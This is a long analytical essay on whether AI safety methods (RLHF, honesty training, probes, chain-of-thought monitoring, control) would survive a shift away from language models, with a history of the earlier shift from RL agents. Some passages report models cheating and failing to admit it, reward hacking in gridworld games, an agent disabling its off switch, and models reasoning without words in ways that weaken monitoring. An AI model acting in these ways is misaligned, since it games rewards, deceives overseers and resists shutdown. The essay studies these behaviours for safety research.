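RLHF requires people who can tell which of two outputs is better. The outputs don't have to be text, and researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots before chatbots. RLHF also doesn't require a particular learning algorithm. Evolution strategies, for example, need only the single score that the reward model gives each output.

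RLHF depends on pretraining in other ways. The model must already produce some good answers for people to prefer, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps only if that model is already reasonably good. If an agent learned everything from reward, people could still compare two videos of its behaviour, but their preferences would have to shape that behaviour from scratch.

Developers also train models on written principles, for instance by having another model judge answers against a document that describes good conduct. This works well with a model that understands the document. An agent without language couldn't learn the principles by reading them, but a language model could score its behaviour. Those scores would be an ordinary reward function, with the problem of undetected lies that Byrnes describes.

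Continual learning would be a problem for both kinds of training. Developers now apply them before release and rely on the effects lasting. If an agent went on learning from a reward such as a company's profits, it could gradually lose habits that the reward didn't reinforce. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* suggests teaching such a system through continued interaction, as people raise children, but gives no method.

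### Honesty training

Some researchers train models to report their own misconduct. After finishing a task, the model reports whether it broke any rules, and training rewards an accurate report, or "confession", even if the model broke them. Most of this work is at an early stage. Many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that, with enough effort, this training could become a central part of oversight as chains of thought become less informative.

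UK AISI has tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every one tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Honesty training needs a system that can describe what it did, and developers who know the truth in enough cases to reward accurate reports. A new component or learning algorithm wouldn't remove either condition. An agent that learned from experience would also have to be taught a language, and it would lack the examples of sincere confession that human text provides to a language model. For any system, the main doubt is whether honesty learned on cases developers can check extends to cases they can't.

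### Deliberately misaligned test models

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then test whether auditors can find it. This is one of the few ways to measure whether an auditing method works, because the researchers already know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a model to test their translation method. AI agents using the method did better than agents using other tools, and could find the flaw even without seeing the training data that produced it.

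This only requires some way to train a chosen behaviour into the system, so it should still work after any of the three changes. But a flaw that researchers put in deliberately may differ from one that arises by accident. Researchers can compare the two in language models, since developers have caught released models lying and cheating. They might have no examples of accidental flaws in a new kind of system for some time.

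### How the methods compare

The table also includes control, which uses monitors and restricted permissions. Much control research assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Taylor and colleagues warn that watching actions alone is not enough, because it works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

| Method | What it needs | New component | Learning from experience | New learning algorithm |
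|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | Observable behaviour that stays the same after the test | Survives | Survives with new tests | Survives, but results expire if learning continues |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning that the model has to write out in readable language | Depends on the component | Probably fails | Survives if the system still learns from text |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Internal activity in which concepts form simple patterns | Mostly survives | Probably survives, but features are harder to name | Uncertain |
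| Translating activity into text | A model that can write | Survives | Needs a separate translator | Survives if the system still learns from text |
| RLHF | Behaviour people can compare, and a good starting point | Survives | Comparisons survive, the drift penalty doesn't | Survives if pretraining does |
| Training on written principles | A system that understands language | Survives | Needs a language model as judge | Survives if the system still learns from text |
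| Honesty training | A system that can report on itself, and reports people can check | Survives | Needs language teaching first | Probably survives |
| Misaligned test models | A way to train in a chosen flaw | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Control | A program with limited permissions | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Each verdict assumes that only one thing changes. Brain-like AGI would probably combine a new algorithm with learning from experience, so the methods in the last column that work only if the system learns from text would fail. Most of the methods that would still work test or contain a system, while those that shape its goals would need the most rebuilding.

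### The argument for direct transfer

Someone who accepts these verdicts can still argue that research on language models is good preparation for a successor, because researchers could repeat most of their experiments on the new system. This argument assumes that the successor is at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do particular things.

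Testers could then use existing behavioural tests directly. Interpretability researchers could try sparse autoencoders again, with the improvements from years of work on language models. Researchers would also know which experiments are worth doing. For example, they have trained language models on tasks with exploitable scoring and checked whether the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved elsewhere. They could give a different kind of agent the same tasks, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work of adapting the software. Most of the recent papers that don't concern chains of thought look fairly easy to repeat this way.

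Even if the details of today's models become obsolete, research on them may still be useful. A good paper contributes a question as well as a result, and the question may apply to any capable system.

The main objection is that a different system might generalise differently from its training. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system's behaviour. Researchers have also found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it worse in many other ways, plausibly because these traits go together in human writing and the model picks up a whole character. An agent never trained on text would have no such character to pick up, so the same experiment could produce the opposite result.

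The methods of today's safety research are likely to transfer to a new paradigm better than the findings, but much of what researchers now know consists of findings. They would have to establish these again on the new system before using them to protect anyone, and they may not have enough time to do so.

The argument that safety research would transfer to a successor is strongest for systems close to today's, such as a language model that learns by updating a store of memories or one that relies heavily on a symbolic program. It is weaker for an agent that learned to pursue goals before it learned much about the world. Even if most research transferred to such an agent, the argument wouldn't settle how many people should work on language models, because it doesn't compare their work with what else they could do.

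### Tests on recurrent networks

The audit above is mostly reasoning, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of recurrent language model that performed about as well as transformers of the same size.

The first method was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, including flattery, making things up and self-preservation. For each behaviour, they subtracted the model's average activity on answers that didn't show it from the average on answers that did. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it was answering.

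Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, and by at most 20 points in a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text. Steering had little effect on flattery or refusal in either model. In a comparison of models with 7 billion weights, steering had a smaller effect on the recurrent model for some behaviours, but the effect was more consistent from layer to layer.

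Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models in a new way, by changing their fixed-size memory. They subtracted RWKV's memory after the prompt "Write in English" from its memory after "Use French", then added half the difference to its memory just before it replied to a request for a story about dogs. RWKV told the story in French.

The second method, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. A small translator at each layer converts the activity there into a guess at the next token. In the recurrent models, as in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer. Paulo and colleagues explain that the method works without attention. It needs each layer to add its contribution to a running total, as the layers of modern recurrent networks do.

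The third experiment is closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues trained eleven versions each of Mamba and the comparable transformer to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice, which the models answered truthfully, and used the probes to look for the right answers to hard questions with Bob.

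Each probe's score is how often it would rank a true case above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. The subject of the questions made far more difference than the architecture. For judging the sentiment of a text, the scores were 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on the transformer, but for one kind of arithmetic they were 0.49 and 0.55. Both models were poor at that arithmetic even when trying to answer correctly, so they probably had little knowledge for a probe to find. Detectors meant to spot when a model had switched to giving false answers did slightly worse on Mamba, with a best average of 0.82 compared with 0.85 on the transformer.

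These results support transfer, and they matter more now that several large models combine attention with recurrent layers. But Paulo and colleagues didn't test circuit analysis, which traces a computation through individual components and so seems more likely to depend on what those components are. All their models also learned to predict human text by gradient descent, so the experiment supports the verdicts on a new component but provides no evidence about agents that learn from experience.

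### Diffusion models and reasoning without words

Diffusion language models start with a blank or scrambled passage and fill it in over several rounds, working on many positions at once instead of adding one token at a time. They still learn from human text by backpropagation, so behavioural tests, probes and human comparisons should mostly still work on them.

Chain-of-thought monitoring would be less straightforward for a diffusion model. An ordinary model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the answer can depend on what it has written. A diffusion model could settle part of the answer first and fill in the reasoning around it. A monitor might have to follow the successive drafts to tell which came first.

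A model that reasoned without words would be a bigger problem. It could feed its internal activity straight back into the network instead of choosing a token after each step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to remove the words. Davies and Bearman cite several research models that reason this way, but as of October 2026 nobody had confirmed that a leading model did.

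Experts disagree about whether such designs will take over. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that if they do, one of the strongest existing sources of oversight will disappear. Today's agents also usually keep notes and exchange messages in text, which people can inspect afterwards, but Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers or directly in their weights. Probes might still work on such a system, since it would have internal activity to read, but researchers would have no written reasoning to check the probes against.

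### Written reasoning is already becoming less informative

Chain-of-thought monitoring could lose much of its value without any change of paradigm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, among others, described it as a new but fragile opportunity. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

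Davies and Bearman mention media reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can reason more between words. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model was harder to monitor than earlier ones, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

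UK AISI has measured the difficulty of problems that AI models can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the hardest mathematics problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student an estimated six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take an estimated 40 minutes.

DeepMind found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning. That finding becomes less reassuring as models solve harder problems without writing, because fewer tasks then require written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from UK AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

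Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how several stages of development affect monitoring. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily a monitor could catch a model, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

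An earlier OpenAI study was more encouraging. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that their control decreased with more training after pretraining. Wang and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. The two studies may have used different models and kinds of training, but together they show how quickly a finding about language models can become outdated, even when the next system is also a language model.

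The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train models to have informative chains of thought, much as they train them to behave well. Its method substantially restored monitoring in test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict the safety behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. But a model could learn to produce reasoning that satisfies the monitor, so the training must avoid making the model better at choosing what to reveal. Such training also can't help much if developers adopt a design that doesn't need written reasoning.

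Developers rely on several safety methods at once, so losing one can multiply the share of harmful plans that go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain-of-thought monitor misses 10% of harmful plans, an action monitor misses 30%, and probes miss 40%. If their failures are independent, all three together miss 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.2%. Without the chain-of-thought monitor, the other two miss 12%, ten times as many.

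Anthropic is already preparing for this loss. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so Anthropic needs monitors that read internal activity directly. Another is that people increasingly want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, such as hacking a real system.

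Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic is building production monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This is a sensible response to what is happening to language models now, but the tools themselves rely on language models to translate. They may therefore be no easier than chain-of-thought monitoring to carry over to a successor that never learned from human text.

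## What happened to safety research when AI moved from game-playing agents to language models

The kind of AI that safety researchers study has already changed once. From about 2015 to 2022, much of their technical work was on reinforcement learning agents that played games or moved simulated robots. Then language models became the most capable AI, and researchers could see how much of the earlier work still applied.

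*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out much of the agenda for that period. It described five ways an office-cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because that was quicker (a side effect), or disable its own vision so that it saw no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out someone's phone because the robot's owners couldn't check every decision (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new techniques (safe exploration), or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they were dangerous (distributional shift). Amodei and colleagues wrote mostly about RL agents and supervised learning, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

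A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented eight safety problems as small games on a grid. Each game gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score of how well the agent does what the designers want. Two of the best RL agents of the time learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in games where the two differed.

By 2026 the main lines of work from this period had fared very differently:

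| Line of work | Aim | What carried over to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Learn a reward from people's judgements | A working method |
| Reward hacking | Stop agents exploiting flaws in their reward | The concept and some tests |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise well when checking is expensive | The concept, which led to new methods |
| Side-effect measures | Discourage needless changes to the surroundings | The concept, with a few recent attempts to adapt the methods |
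| Safe interruption | Build agents that neither avoid nor seek interruption | The concept only |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Have an agent help a person while working out what the person wants | The concept only |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Explain why a well-trained agent can pursue the wrong goal somewhere new | The concept only |
| Safe exploration | Prevent damage while an agent is still learning | Hardly anything |

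### From backflips to chatbots

Reward modelling is the clear success. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to train a reward model for the agent, as developers now do for language models in RLHF.

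This reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip. If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The experiments showed that training AI on human judgements could be practical. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to had thought it would cost too much. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which nobody knew how to write a reward for, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

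The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. But in the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the real score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars.

Christiano tried the method on a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. The first substantial version used GPT-2, a pretrained transformer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) needed only 5,000 comparisons to make it continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the original model's writing 86% of the time. They had people choose among four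 options instead of two and extended the formula accordingly. They also penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, as developers still do.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to requests from paying customers, producing InstructGPT. The paper reports that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining.

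InstructGPT's first training step, on examples of good answers, also had a precedent in games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined expert demonstrations with human preference comparisons, and their agents became superhuman at two of nine games without seeing the score. So most of the RLHF method existed before anyone used it on a large language model, but the early version didn't start from a pretrained model.

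### Reward hacking, from Pong to reasoning models

The method's main weakness, that the learned reward can capture only part of the task, carried over to language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented this.

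Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, their models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People didn't prefer these summaries to the article's first three sentences, but they did prefer them to human-written ones, possibly because they were checking for accuracy and copied sentences are easy to check.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trace the problem from there to flattery in OpenAI's chat models and then to reasoning models. Reward hacking in reasoning models is more complex and can do more harm because these models act on their own in real software. Most of these cases were found only after the models were built. To study reward hacking under controlled conditions, Çağatan and Zhao rewrote the Gridworlds as text.

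In one game, the agent is supposed to drive a boat around a track and gets a reward for entering certain squares in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one of these squares and back off. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued. Its hidden score was about 13 out of a maximum of roughly 45. A reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps and scored about the maximum.

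Some of the bad scores probably came from confusion, because Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell the models what the games were about. When they told a weaker version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which closed about half the gap to the reasoning version. They conclude that unclear instructions weren't the main cause of failure, but this result suggests that the instructions caused much of it in that game.

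The training experiments are harder to dismiss. Four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, were trained directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a high-reward strategy immediately, so they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompting them to explore didn't help, nor did several standard adjustments to the training.

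Gallego (2026) ran five of the games on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. Between rounds, each model reviewed its own play and wrote new rules for itself. In the boat game, Claude first drove the right way round, but after reviewing only its rewards, it usually ended with a hidden score of −10 instead of 20. Gallego counts this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it looks more like a failed attempt at reward hacking.

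Gallego also found a remedy that the RL agents of 2017 couldn't have used. After each dangerous step, the model received a warning that didn't explain what was wrong. Claude worked out rules such as which side of a box was unsafe to push from, and in its final round it typically triggered no warnings in any of the five games. Gallego estimates that ordinary reinforcement learning would need thousands of training steps to learn the same thing. But the warnings depend on someone recognising the danger, which is easy in a grid and often hard elsewhere.

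### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues hoped to find a general penalty for side effects, so that programmers wouldn't have to list everything a robot shouldn't disturb. An obvious candidate is to penalise any change from the starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything.

Later researchers measured lost options instead. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed on AXRP (2021), penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that it could otherwise have brought about. Attainable utility preservation, devised by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

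penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after the action. Suppose one extra goal is to deliver the vase, worth 10 points. Breaking the vase reduces Qᵢ from 10 to 0, so the penalty is 10. If the shortcut that breaks the vase saves 3 points and the designer counts the penalty at half weight, the shortcut is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and the robot goes around the vase. The penalty also applies when an action raises Qᵢ, which discourages an agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need.

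Little of this applied to chatbots that only wrote text. Turner wrote in October 2024 that AI had not taken the longer route through robotics and deep reinforcement learning that he had expected in 2018–2021.

The question came back once language models could delete files and send emails. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions by whether someone can reverse them, and cites relative reachability. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner's penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language agent. Such papers are still exceptions. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly raised the issue when evaluating language agents, for instance by having another model imitate the tools so that mistakes do no damage.

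### The off switch

In one of the Gridworlds, a robot has to pass a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the game. It can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the robot isn't stopped. If it is stopped, it loses a point per step up to the 100-step limit, so the average is (42 − 100)/2 = −29. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38, so an agent that only maximizes reward will press the button.

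One proposed solution was for people to override the agent's actions and train it with an algorithm whose learning isn't affected by the overrides. Q-learning meets this condition because it estimates the value of the best available action, whatever the agent did. Overrides do affect policy-gradient methods, although a simple change can sometimes fix that. Developers now tune language models mostly with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, so the Q-learning result doesn't apply to them. That result also concerned agents that learn from repeated interruptions, whereas a language model can reason about being switched off the first time it happens.

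The test is still usable, but its results are hard to interpret. In Gallego's runs without danger warnings, Claude consistently pressed the button, while Gemini usually did not. Neither had been told that anyone wanted the off switch to work. In Çağatan and Zhao's runs, the reasoning version of Qwen3 got an excellent safety score because it mistook the square marked "I" for an item to collect. It moved onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it must have collected the item.

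### Ideas that left few methods behind

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch and ask. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences. So this links the idea to RLHF, but only loosely, because a reward model doesn't initiate queries and a chatbot trained on its scores needn't be uncertain about what people want.

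Goal misgeneralisation occurs when training rewards the right thing but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In a well-known example, an agent learned to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Researchers kept using the term for language models, but its meaning sometimes changed. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) names goal misgeneralisation as a higher risk for language agents, but attributes it to "poorly defined or evolving objectives", which is closer to a badly chosen reward.

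Research on safe exploration mostly stayed in robotics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an active field with its own tests, such as Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Language model developers had little need for these methods, because a model does no harm by trying a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. That need may grow as more training involves real tools.

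### How far the case can be trusted

The change from RL agents to language models is a fairly easy test of whether safety research transfers between paradigms. Both are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and developers still used reinforcement learning to tune the new models. The change also helped safety research because language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, while the earlier agents had no knowledge of people. A move back towards agents without language would lose that advantage.

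Many of the same people also moved to language models. Amodei and Christiano worked on both "Concrete Problems" and the 2017 experiments. Jan Leike, who led the Gridworlds paper, later co-led the team behind InstructGPT. By then the team was citing the Gridworlds as an example of how abstract alignment research had been. According to her profile at MATS, a research training programme, Krakovna now focuses on deceptive alignment and AI control. Their experience may have carried over better than their results. It would help less if people with no connection to today's safety teams developed a successor to language models.

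It is also hard to tell why a line of work faded. Some alignment researchers doubted even at the time that side-effect measures would help with the central problems, so the change of paradigm may have had little to do with their decline. Christiano has argued that much early alignment work was needed only if learning from human judgements turned out to be too expensive. If he is right, RLHF made some of the other lines of work unnecessary. Nobody has counted the projects that led nowhere, and they are much less visible than a success like ChatGPT.

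Even the success may have mattered less than it seems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that OpenAI's John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, the early experiments only brought the method forward by some years.

This history gives some support to concentrating on language models. The method that lasted was the one its inventors had tested on the most advanced systems of the day, while the more general ideas about interruption and cooperation, which should have been less sensitive to a change of paradigm, produced fewer working tools. But most of the other experimental work didn't become a working method either, so this is only weak evidence that today's methods will survive.

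People who favour a hedge can reply that safety work on game-playing agents produced the standard way of tuning chatbots, even though language models overtook those agents. Some of the other safety work from that period may have been ahead of its time. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that reinforcement learning (RL) researchers have studied the failures of today's AI agents for decades. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that everyone forgot about RL agents when language models arrived, and he wants safety work on them resumed for its original purpose.

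The speed of the transfer does not strongly support either side. Getting from the backflipping robot to InstructGPT took five years, with many of the same people working on it and no dangerous system to deal with in the meantime.

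## How much warning there would be, and whether AI could do the work then

If safety researchers could switch to studying a successor in time, they would have little reason to prepare for it now. Whether they could do so depends on how long the successor would take to become dangerous after its first impressive result, and on how much safety research people and AI systems could do in that time.

### Byrnes's two years

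In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's estimate of two years or less starts when a new kind of AI first does something that looks like a step towards general intelligence, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Until then, he expects that kind of AI to resemble probabilistic programming today, which beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters but which most people ignore.

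He guesses that getting from that first impressive result to superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the low end, a single training run would produce both, perhaps within a week. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario, in which language models lead the way.

His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, so little would be left to discover once someone found it. He adds that the successor wouldn't learn by imitation. Language models became useful quickly by imitating people, but he thinks imitation can only take them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before the system impressed anyone. After that, developers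 could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies of it. If they got stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for mechanisms in the brain that they had missed.

Byrnes concludes that researchers need to work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the successor still seems irrelevant. He doubts that anyone would release it to the public before it became superintelligent, so ordinary users probably wouldn't discover its faults before then. Developers could go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best, and only if one group had a large lead and kept its algorithm secret. He estimated that the successor was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

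### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt argued in the comments that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the new method with language models or have it imitate human data. Either would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. He also doesn't think a simple core implies quick development, because a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, which took many years of research to develop.

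Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero, using figures from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. He estimates that this was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill (a measure of how widely players differ) for slightly less than three times the computation, or about four standard deviations for each tenfold increase. He thinks the true figure is lower, partly because the final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same skill levels, so he gives a range of two to four.

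A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. If each tenfold increase in computation adds two to four standard deviations, closing that gap of 5.5 takes roughly 24 to 560 times as much computation (10^(5.5/4) to 10^(5.5/2)). Greenblatt gives a rounded range of 30 to 300 times. He expects slower returns, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI systems match top humans in practice. At that rate, the last three standard deviations alone, from the best human to strongly superhuman, would take about 300 times as much computation.

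How long a 300-fold increase in computation would take depends on how much the successor uses when it first works. If it first works on ten chips, a laboratory with 3,000 could supply the increase at once. If it first works on the world's largest cluster, and the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, the increase would take about four years, or less if the algorithms also improved. The Go figures therefore support Greenblatt only if he is also right that the successor will first appear at large scale. The companies now trying to build one give mixed evidence on this, since Silver's relies on rented data-centre chips and Sutton's hopes to need very little power.

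### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes agreed that early versions would work worse than later ones. But he thinks a brain-like system missing an essential part would only do things that language models can already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly finished.

He also doubted that imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat his words instead, she would probably learn less well. He therefore expects a system that relies partly on imitation to be no better than a language model, and his estimate covers only progress beyond that level. Greenblatt replied that developers just need some way to use human data. Training on random code repositories makes language models better in many other contexts, so they do more than repeat what they have seen.

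Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, which already played quite well, and compared the successor to language models to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports a different forecast, in which language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the successor would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing power. That would give people much more notice than a small group building a superintelligence in a basement.

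Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. A system with only some of them could be an AGI that was very expensive or no more capable than an unskilled person. Someone replied that the steam engine's inventors improved it gradually, but engineers who copy a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece.

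Greenblatt makes the stronger case that progress would be gradual, because developers have good reason to combine a promising method with what already works. But gradual progress gives little warning if nobody is paying attention. Byrnes himself allows that an early version might be making money in robotics, where specialists could notice it long before the public did. The two sides are also closer than they sound. One commenter who expects slower progress than Byrnes estimated that the change would take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. The lower part of that range overlaps with Byrnes's two years, although people count from different starting points.

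### How long earlier changes took

Earlier methods took between about one and five years to go from a convincing result to wide use:

| Change | First convincing result | Wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | AlexNet, 2012 | Most entries in the same competition, 2013 | 1 year |
| Transformers for language | The first transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Reasoning models | Early version of o1, September 2024 | Part of ChatGPT's standard model, GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 months |

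The end dates are partly a matter of choice. Language researchers had widely adopted the transformer well before ChatGPT, and deep networks spread through image classification sooner than through the rest of AI.

The two short lags were plausibly short because most of what the new method needed already existed. AlexNet ran on two gaming chips, and o1 started from a pretrained model. The transformer's five years went mostly into building up computing power. Leading laboratories now have that power, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten, so if the successor runs well on existing chips, a lag of about a year is a better guess than five. None of the three systems had become dangerous by the end of its lag, so the figures measure how fast a method spreads rather than the whole warning time.

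Reasoning models also show how a new method can change the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of AI ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That fits Greenblatt's expectation that a new method may change the slope of existing trends without causing a sudden jump. However, o1 came out five months after the estimated turning point, so something else may have contributed. Byrnes's argument is also about a successor to language models, and reasoning models are still language models.

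A year would be a short time for safety research, given that RLHF took five to get from simulated robots to InstructGPT.

### Bootstrapping

DeepMind's safety researchers expect AI to do much of the later alignment work. Their 2025 plan says automated researchers may have made human researchers obsolete by the time the most powerful systems arrive. It proposes "bootstrapping", in which people align one generation of AI and that generation helps design and align the next. Eventually, AI would do this better than people could.

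On this view, safety research on language models would help with a successor even if none of the safety methods worked on it directly. The transfer would be indirect: aligned language models could help design the successor's training, test the successor and watch it for signs of trouble. They might also speed up dangerous work, because a model that reliably does what researchers ask can help them invent a successor as well as align one.

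Bootstrapping requires a model that tries its best on problems whose answers are hard to check, and admits when it hasn't solved them. A misaligned model could deliberately do poor research without getting caught. DeepMind's plan has two main defences, alignment and control, but it treats only alignment as making bootstrapping possible, because control measures can limit the harm an untrusted model does without making its research trustworthy.

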